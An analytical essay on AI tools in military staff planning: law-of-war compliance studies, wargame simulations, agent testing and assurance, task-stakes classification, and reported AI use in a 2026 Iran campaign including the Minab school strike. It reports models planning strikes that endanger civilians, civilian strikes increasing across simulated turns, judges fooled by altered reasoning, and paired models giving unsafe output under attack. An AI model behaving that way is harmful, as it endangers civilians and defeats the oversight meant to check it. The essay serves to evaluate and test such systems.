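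Models that score higher in one column tend to score higher in the other, and Li and colleagues conclude that models break rules mainly because they fail to identify them. A comparison of nine models can't establish that, since a better model may be better at both. But asking five of the models to reason before answering raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, which fits the explanation. The researchers suggest a prompt that makes the model list three legal limits before it recommends anything. It would be safer for the legal adviser to write the list, because the model may miss a limit.

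A model can also mention a rule without following it. In the hospital scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 forbade its tanks to fire explosive shells at the building and discussed proportionality and precautions by name. But it then told snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, some of which, the researchers point out, stood in the courtyard next to the hospital. An officer who only skimmed the plan for legal language could have missed this danger.

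### The limits of a model judge

The judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested, and they came first, second and fourth on compliance. A model that misses a legal problem when planning may also miss it when judging, so this arrangement could favor them.

Li and colleagues compared five candidate judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. The percentages they report imply that 13 decisions were lawful and 14 were not. With the experts' checklists, each judge missed one to three of the 14 violations and wrongly flagged at most one of the 13 lawful decisions. One in 13 is about 8%, as large as Opus's entire violation rate. The test can therefore distinguish a model that complies 92% of the time from one that complies 31% of the time, but it cannot show whether the best models break the law in 8% of cases or hardly ever.

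Without the checklists, the same judges missed four to six of the 14 violations. This result is the most relevant to a staff, because an officer who simply asks a chatbot whether a plan is lawful has given it no checklist.

Li and colleagues included no human comparison group, so we don't know how a tired operations officer would score. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models may do better.

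### Choices over many turns

A planning tool may run for days, revising its options as the situation changes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models' choices develop over a longer crisis. In each of 90 simulations, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the options were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

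| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

Six countries could take up to 252 actions per simulation (6 × 14 × 3), so Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was about 1.4% of the maximum. A tester who looked at one decision at a time would probably have seen nothing wrong, even though the average simulation included more than three such strikes.

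The choices also got worse over time. Drinkall used three historical cases to estimate the expected civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These figures show a tendency but do not predict what a staff's tool would do. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and no staff would offer a refugee camp as an option. All three models are also old now. Still, the trend is a good reason to test a long-running tool over its full planning cycle.

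### Why agents are hard to test

The Department of War promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined what such a promise can mean. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

Richard and colleagues organize the problem as an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim under real conditions. The argument is the weak part for agents. A tool can pass every test and still behave differently in the field, because the tests rely on assumptions that agents undermine. They sort these assumptions into four groups.

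Testers assume they can specify the system in advance. They divide possible inputs into classes and try one or two from each. But an agent chooses its own sources and tools as it works, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences. In the review's example, an agent proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A tester might put both in the class "unit transfers" and check only the harmless one.

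Testing rules also assume that the system is stable, so that last month's results still hold. But an agent with a memory carries its earlier conclusions into the next day's work. When the watch changes, the new officer may inherit a guess that the agent now treats as an observation. Because the software version is the same, the usual procedure doesn't trigger a new test.

Another assumption is that testing the parts reveals something about the whole. Suppose separate agents plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan can be sound on its own but assume a different position for the same battalion, and the contradiction appears only when someone combines the plans. The review cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output less than 3% of the time when they used either of two models alone, but 43% of the time when they used both together.

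The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. Officers have little time to intervene if an agent produces recommendations faster than they can read them. Approval rates are a poor measure of supervision because they rise both when the agent improves and when officers stop checking its recommendations. Richard and colleagues want headquarters to record rejections and the reasons for them. They leave open how to prove that supervision works, since that requires experiments with people, which would have to measure automation bias among other things.

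They base their case against current testing mostly on how agents are built. They ran no tests, and classified programs may already have solved some of these problems. The reasoning is convincing for memory and for combined agents, where the mechanism is clear.

### Claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues think that narrower claims can survive if the methods for testing them mature. Four matter most for planning:

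- The tool works for a stated role under stated conditions, in the way a self-driving car may be approved only for certain roads and weather.
- Testers can recognize a bad path as well as a bad answer, for instance an agent that reached the right fuel figure from last week's report.
- Software blocks certain actions before they happen, such as sending an order without a commander's approval.
- Testers know how much the output varies when they run the same task many times.

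A model judge can help sort through the records for the second of these, but according to the review, such judges are better suited to exploration than to certification. The review cites a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

### An assurance case for one drafting tool

The tool that turned a plans officer's transcript into an order at Fort Polk is a good candidate for a narrow claim. If it keeps no memory between orders and searches no files, it falls outside the review's scope, which excludes single-exchange tools. That makes it much easier to test. A brigade might make this claim:

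> Given a transcript of up to thirty minutes and the approved list of control measures, the tool produces, in at least 95% of cases, a draft of paragraph 3 that contains no invented unit, line or time and omits no stated condition.

The evidence would be transcripts from past exercises, the drafts the tool made from them, and error counts by officers from another unit. Even if the tool makes no errors, the brigade needs 59 transcripts to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of drafts contain errors, because 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. At three orders per rotation, 59 transcripts would take about 20 rotations, so a training center would have to collect them from many brigades.

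Running a few transcripts many times is not a substitute. If m drafts come from each transcript and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n drafts are worth only about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Sixty drafts from six transcripts, with ρ = 0.5, are worth 60 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 11. Eleven clean results rule out only a failure rate above about 24%. The repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much the drafts vary.

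The argument has to include reasons to believe that exercise transcripts resemble real ones. The officers, order format and headsets may be the same, but real transcripts may include more interruptions, more foreign-language place names and speakers who haven't slept, so the test set should include some of each. The claim also doesn't cover whether the plan is good or lawful, since even a perfect draft will omit the hospital if the plans officer forgot it.

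Richard and colleagues want evidence to have an expiry condition and an owner. For this tool, the conditions could be:

| Event | What the brigade must do |
|---|---|
| New model version or new prompt | Run and mark all the transcripts again |
| New transcription software or headsets | Start again from the sound recordings |
| A kind of operation missing from the tests, such as a river crossing | Add transcripts of that kind before relying on the tool |
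| The tool gains a memory or can search files | Build a new case, because it is now closer to an agent |
| An officer finds an invented line in a signed order | Suspend the claim until someone explains the error |
| Six months without any change | Mark a sample of recent drafts |

The first row will come up most often. Given the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, the evidence could go out of date several times a year. A computer can rerun 59 transcripts in an afternoon, but officers need 118 hours to mark them, at two hours each. Software can check the names and lines, so the officers need to look only for lost conditions. The review also suggests keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and feeding it a sample of live work. If the copy and the tool in use start producing different orders from the same transcript, the owner knows something has changed, even if the supplier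 never announced an update.

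## What separates a low-stakes task from a high-stakes one?

A planning task is low-stakes if a mistake would do little damage, someone could still correct it, a reader could easily find it, and there is time to look. The type of document is a poor guide to any of these conditions. For example, copying a phase line onto a map is clerical work, but an error can put friendly troops under their own artillery fire. Most proposed rules still sort tasks by type, probably because a busy officer can apply them without judging each case.

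### The commander's work and the staff's work

In their article for the Modern War Institute, the captains who planned at Fort Polk base their distinction on ADP 5-0, the Army's doctrine on operations. In their reading, the commander owns the conceptual part of planning, which includes framing the problem, defining the end state, choosing the decisive operation and accepting risk. The staff does the labor of maintaining running estimates, synchronizing units, comparing options and turning the commander's guidance into orders. The brigade let models help with that labor but kept them out of the commander's part, including permission to fire and the signature.

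This rule has two advantages. Every officer already knows which decisions belong to the commander, so a unit can write the rule into its standing procedures before an exercise, as the captains advise. The rule also makes clear who is responsible for the plan.

The captains call the commander's functions "nondelegable to machines", but they recommend prohibiting a model from writing the intent only "without explicit human validation". Read literally, that allows a model to write the intent if the commander approves it. A brigade that adopts the rule should decide whether to allow this or to prohibit models from writing the intent at all.

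A bigger difficulty is that some of the most dangerous errors are in the staff's labor. At Aldin, 1st Battalion has to clear the east bank as far as phase line ASH. Suppose the order also lets the artillery fire at anything east of ASH without asking the infantry first. A model copies the line's position from the plans officer's notes into the fire support overlay. In a six-figure grid reference, three digits give the east-west position in steps of 100 meters. If 465 becomes 456, the artillery's copy of ASH lies

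(465 − 456) × 100 m = 900 m

west of the real line. Soldiers who have advanced to the real ASH are now standing where the guns may fire freely.

Nobody delegated a command decision in this case. The captains know this danger and rely on section chiefs to catch such errors. But the soldiers' safety then depends on that checking, and the rule doesn't help a section chief decide which of several hundred details to check first.

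The commander's intent matters more than almost any single coordinate, but a mistake in it is easier to catch because it is only a few sentences long and the commander knows what he wants. If a draft says his purpose is to destroy the enemy company when he wants to get the division across the river, he will notice at once.

### Canter's five stages

Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, divides the work of action officers, who draft papers and coordinate offices in Washington, into stages. He illustrates each stage with a task he once received. A departing deputy had ordered a new tool that would merge operational and intelligence reports by a fixed date. The memo named no contact, went to several offices by mistake, and reached Canter weeks overdue. The tool also depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist.

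| Stage | What Canter would automate | What he would leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Starting tasks that recur or that a law demands | Ownership of the task |
| Assignment | Sending work to the right office | Tasks that fit no office's responsibilities |
| Analysis | Digging deeper and criticizing the plan, once an officer has framed the problem | The first framing: who, what, when, where and why |
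| Deliverable | Finished products, when agents become reliable enough | Knowledge of budgets and of the organization |
| Implementation | Collecting updates and writing status reports | The pressure to get the job done |

He considers assignment the best candidate because software that has processed the organization charts will route work faster and more accurately than a person. He does not test this claim, but it is plausible for an office that receives thousands of memos. He considers analysis the riskiest stage because officers who let a model frame the problem may be unable to explain their conclusions. This fits the evidence on mission analysis, where models missed most of what the documents implied but did not state.

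Canter's scheme is better than the doctrinal one at showing where thinking happens, but it doesn't transfer easily to a brigade. The deliverable in the Pentagon is usually a paper that others will read and argue about, while at Aldin it is an order that battalions will carry out, so a copying error in the order may do more harm than a weak argument in the analysis.

Assigning work to offices can also cause harm. Canter imagines software that drops some offices from the coordination of an urgent task when delay would do more harm than an incomplete review. He recognizes the danger and would leave such choices to older, rule-based software whose reasoning people can trace. In a headquarters planning an attack, the office that slows things down may be the legal adviser's. It is easy to leave that office off a distribution list, and the finished plan won't show the omission.

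Canter thinks automation would have improved the assignment and analysis of his doomed task without changing the outcome, and that too much of it would have made a bad idea look more credible.

### Prediction, judgment and surroundings

Economists also distinguish between prediction and judgment. Brookings (2020) argued that cheaper machine prediction makes human judgment more valuable, as new technology generally does for the skills that complement it. For a convoy route, the chance of an ambush is a prediction, while the number of extra minutes worth spending to avoid one is a judgment. The distinction helps reveal value judgments that software has supplied without anyone noticing. It is less useful for measuring danger, because a wrong load limit for a bridge can lead to a collapse under a tank even though the limit involves no judgment.

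Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI succeeds in favorable institutional conditions, which war may not provide. On this view, the same task can be low-stakes in one setting and high-stakes in another. Planning a supply route between two bases at home, on roads that the state inspects every year, is routine. Planning one at Aldin uses the same software and the same form, but an enemy has an interest in making the map wrong.

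### Four questions to ask of any task

A staff can take account of all this by asking how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, how easily a reader could find it, and how long he has before someone acts on it. A rough formula shows how the answers combine:

expected harm = p × (1 − d) × (1 − r) × H.

As before, p is the chance of an error and d is the chance that a reviewer catches it. r is the chance that someone corrects a missed error after release, before it does damage, and H is the size of the damage. Time has no separate symbol because it acts by changing d and r. An officer who needs 40 minutes to check an overlay but has only ten will leave most of it unchecked, which lowers d.

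The numbers below are invented, with the harm from a wrong room in a memo set at 1:

| Error | p | d | r | H | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong room in a memo | 5% | 50% | 90% | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Phase line 900 m out, officer checks | 1% | 90% | 50% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Phase line 900 m out, straight to the guns | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 10 |

The model gets the phase line wrong less often than it gets the room wrong, and the reviewer checks the phase line more carefully, but the expected harm from the phase line is still 200 times as large. Sending the phase line straight to the guns without review multiplies that harm by another 20, although the model and its error rate are the same.

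Nobody can measure a missed meeting and a soldier's death on the same scale, and an average can make a rare disaster look tolerable. The formula is more useful for finding which factor a staff can change. A staff can rarely reduce H, but it can often raise d by allowing more time, or r by having the battalions brief the order back.

### Seven tasks at Aldin

The answers for seven products from 2nd Brigade's staff might look like this. They are judgments about one invented mission, and some would change for a different mission.

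| Task | Worst likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | How easily can a reader find an error? | Time before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on rehearsal times | Some officers miss the rehearsal | Yes, with another message | Easily | Hours |
| Second warning order | Reconnaissance troops scout the wrong place | Only while the brigade can reach them | Easily for a wrong name, poorly for a missing task | Often minutes |
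| Synchronization matrix | The artillery stops before the infantry arrives | Yes, until the attack starts | Software can compare cells with the order; people tire | About a day |
| Fuel estimate | Tanks stop on the far bank | Yes, while there is time to bring more fuel | Easily for the sums, poorly for missing vehicles | Hours |
| Convoy route | Trucks meet an ambush or a bridge collapses | Until the column passes the last turning | Easily for the inputs; the bridge needs a visit | About a day |
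| Fire support plan | Shells hit civilians or friendly troops | No, once the guns fire | Easily for coordinates; old information about a building looks correct | A day for planned targets, minutes for new ones |
| Commander's intent | The brigade pursues the wrong purpose | Until the battalions commit their troops | At once for the commander, hardly at all for anyone else | Hours |

As the three warning orders show, a document's name is a poor guide to its stakes. A later message can correct most mistakes in the first order, but reconnaissance troops leave on the second. A wrong grid reference in the second order can send several soldiers to the wrong place, and they may be keeping radio silence when the mistake is found.

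Reversibility usually has a deadline, which the fuel estimate makes easy to calculate. Suppose a model estimates that the brigade's fuel will last 24 hours but leaves out the recovery vehicles and some generators, so that the brigade actually burns fuel 10% faster. The fuel then lasts

24 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 21.8 hours.

If a new delivery takes 12 hours to arrive, the logistics officer has about 9.8 hours to discover the mistake in the fuel estimate. Until then, correcting it takes a radio call and some extra trucks. After that, the tanks will run out of fuel before the delivery arrives. She can use this deadline to plan her checks, for instance by comparing the estimate with actual fuel levels six hours into the operation.

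The rehearsal can catch some errors in the synchronization matrix, because commanders walk through the plan in order and a battalion commander may notice that the artillery stops too early. But it only checks the parts of the plan it covers. If the staff lets a model change the matrix after the rehearsal, they lose that protection and may not realize it.

The commander's intent is hard to classify because an error in it could misdirect 4,000 soldiers, but the commander can spot one faster than anyone can check a fuel table. The main objection to having a model write it is that he can check the draft only against what he wants. If he has not decided what he wants, he may accept a fluent draft instead of deciding for himself. Delegating it also saves him very little time, because the text is so short.

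A reader of the fire support plan can check that the coordinates match the target list, but he can't tell from his desk whether a grain store is still used as one. Missing such a change is the most worrying error in the table because the document still looks right, agrees with its source and passes every software check.

### When nobody reads the output

All seven answers assume that an officer reads the product first. Without that step, several tasks move into a higher class:

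| Task | Stakes if an officer checks it | Stakes if the output goes straight into use |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | Low | Low, unless other software reads it |
| Warning order | Medium | High: troops leave on it |
| Synchronization matrix | Medium | High if units take their timings directly from it |
| Fuel estimate | Medium | High if software orders the deliveries |
| Convoy route | Medium | High if drivers receive it on their screens |
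| Fire support plan | High | High, and nobody is left to stop an error |
| Commander's intent | High | High, and the intent is no longer the commander's |

Even the memo can be unsafe to delegate if other software acts on it. Suppose staff use it to announce that the ford is closed on Tuesday for a rehearsal. An agent that updates the brigade's road map reads the memo and marks the ford as closed, with no end date. That night, because the ford is marked closed, the route solver sends the fuel trucks over the uninspected bridge. The memo was accurate, but the person who approved it had checked it only as a notice to officers.

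A staff should classify an output's stakes by its next use and find out which other systems will read it. This is harder now that AI agents can pass information directly between systems. Before, someone had to retype a memo into the map and would probably have questioned a closed ford listed as open.

### Three seconds to the cockpit

Air Force special operations crews deliberately removed the reading step in the 2026 war with Iran. On the first day, their drones and other aircraft were flying near air defenses that the crews could not see well, while intelligence agencies held better information at Top Secret level. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to move that information to a cockpit or a drone's control station. A small team used AI "bots" to convert the relevant data to Secret level and deliver it in two or three seconds, Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee in May,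 as reported by Seck (2026) in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*.

Conley described people as "on the loop", meaning they supervise the flow and can step in but do not handle every item. Nobody can read and approve a report in three seconds, so this output goes straight into use.

The task looks high-stakes by the four questions. A missed threat could lead to the loss of an aircraft, which nobody can undo, and the crew has almost no time and no access to the original report. But the old procedure was dangerous too. It took 20 to 30 minutes, in which a drone flying at 300 km/h covers 100 to 150 km, far enough to enter a missile battery's range before the warning arrives. The new procedure takes three seconds, in which the drone covers 250 meters. A staff order due tomorrow has no comparable reason to skip review.

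Errors in the warnings also differ in severity. A false warning causes a detour, while a missed threat leaves the crew no worse off than under the old system, provided they don't take an empty screen as proof of safety.

To turn Top Secret reports into Secret ones, the tool has to remove whatever would reveal how the agencies got the information. If it reveals a satellite's capability, no later message can undo the disclosure. The safest design would send only a fixed form, as with captured documents. A language model that rewrites the report in prose would be riskier, because any sentence could still contain a revealing detail.

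The team's design is not public, and Conley did not say that the bots were generative models. He told the senators that data showed the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. But he commands the force that built it, and Seck reports no count of false warnings, missed threats or excessive disclosures. The gain in speed is credible, but it is unclear whether the crews could trust a blank part of the screen.

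### What Claude did for Central Command

The other case from Iran is less clear. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, and published accounts disagree about what Claude produced.

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Air Force Times also cites the Post, but reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. It adds that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

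Other reports describe a smaller role for Claude. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), it is an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other components and does not directly recommend targets. Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had a language model. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that Claude scans and summarizes documents for Maven, and that Maven can suggest and rank targets.

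A source close to Anthropic likewise told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. This denial is weak evidence, because Anthropic apparently can't see what the Pentagon types into the model. According to Amnesty International USA, the company's chief executive has admitted that he does not know whether or how the software helped select targets.

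Some writers are most likely attributing to Claude what Maven did as a whole. Summarizing documents is the best-supported use of Claude. Ranking targets and drafting legal justifications are possible but less certain. The figure of 1,000 is weak evidence for any of these uses because it may count targets struck rather than targets a language model proposed.

People did review the results, at least formally. Department policy requires a person to select every target, Defense One reports, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the command's Admiral Brad Cooper has said humans make the final decisions to strike. For targets chosen in advance, reviewers normally check again 24 to 48 hours before the attack, according to Albergotti, and military lawyers examine the list. None of these accounts says how many reviewers there were or how long they spent on each target. Reviewing 1,000 targets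 for ten minutes each would take 167 hours of work, or about seven people working for 24 hours. A large headquarters could do that, but ten minutes is not long to establish what a building is used for.

Because of this speed, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*.

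### From a summary to a strike

Document summaries sound like office work, and on GenAI.mil they mostly are. In a targeting headquarters, the same product can end as a bomb. Defense One, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes the process in six steps:

1. A commander asks for options in a given scenario.
2. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places such as schools that nobody may strike.
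3. A specialist matches targets with available weapons.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences.
5. The plans staff turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff uses the plan to write orders for the air units.

Suppose a model summarizes a long file on a military compound and omits a line about one building's new civilian entrance. The summary is used at the second step. After that, the weapons specialist sees a building of a certain size and material, the lawyer sees a barracks, and the planner sees one of several hundred points to hit on the first day. Even if they all work carefully, each is checking a different question, and the only person who might have asked who uses the building was the one reading the summary.

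Planning becomes targeting when an officer treats a sentence written to inform people as a settled fact about a place, which can happen at more than one step. A headquarters can catch this by requiring someone to read the original documents before any place moves from a summary to a target list. Staff then read the few files that could lead to a strike, while the model saves them time on the many that don't.

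### The school at Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. AP (2026) found that there was still no final official account more than 120 days later. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by October 23.

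According to the preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. People familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post (2026) that the strike was probably due to an error on the target list. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was in a system that did not connect with the others.

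In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, not AI, but later Bloomberg reporting implicates both. According to EconoTimes' summary of that reporting, Maven took the site from records that still labeled it a military facility and recommended it for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

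According to the reports, Maven was part of the process that led to the strike, but the Pentagon has not confirmed any finding about AI's role. None of the reports establishes that Claude or any other generative model handled the entry for the school, and Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the attack.

The evidence so far counts against relying on the doctrinal line for safety. By every official account, people kept the decisions that the line reserves for them, and the strike still hit a school. The reported error was in record-keeping, which is on the staff's side of the line. Defense One concludes that targeting had become too fast for people to verify the data. Speed may well have removed the last chance to catch the mistake, but the record had been wrong for at least nine years, so there was also plenty of time to correct it earlier.

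An error that is easy to find does as much harm as a hidden one if nobody is assigned to check for it. This error was not especially hard to find. Newer satellite images showed the walls and a separate entrance, and Albergotti points out that an ordinary internet search would have turned up the school.

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes so that Maven flags inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The software still cannot correct the military's official databases. An analyst who sees the flag and removes a school from today's target list must also get someone to change the record, or the next plan will start from the old entry.
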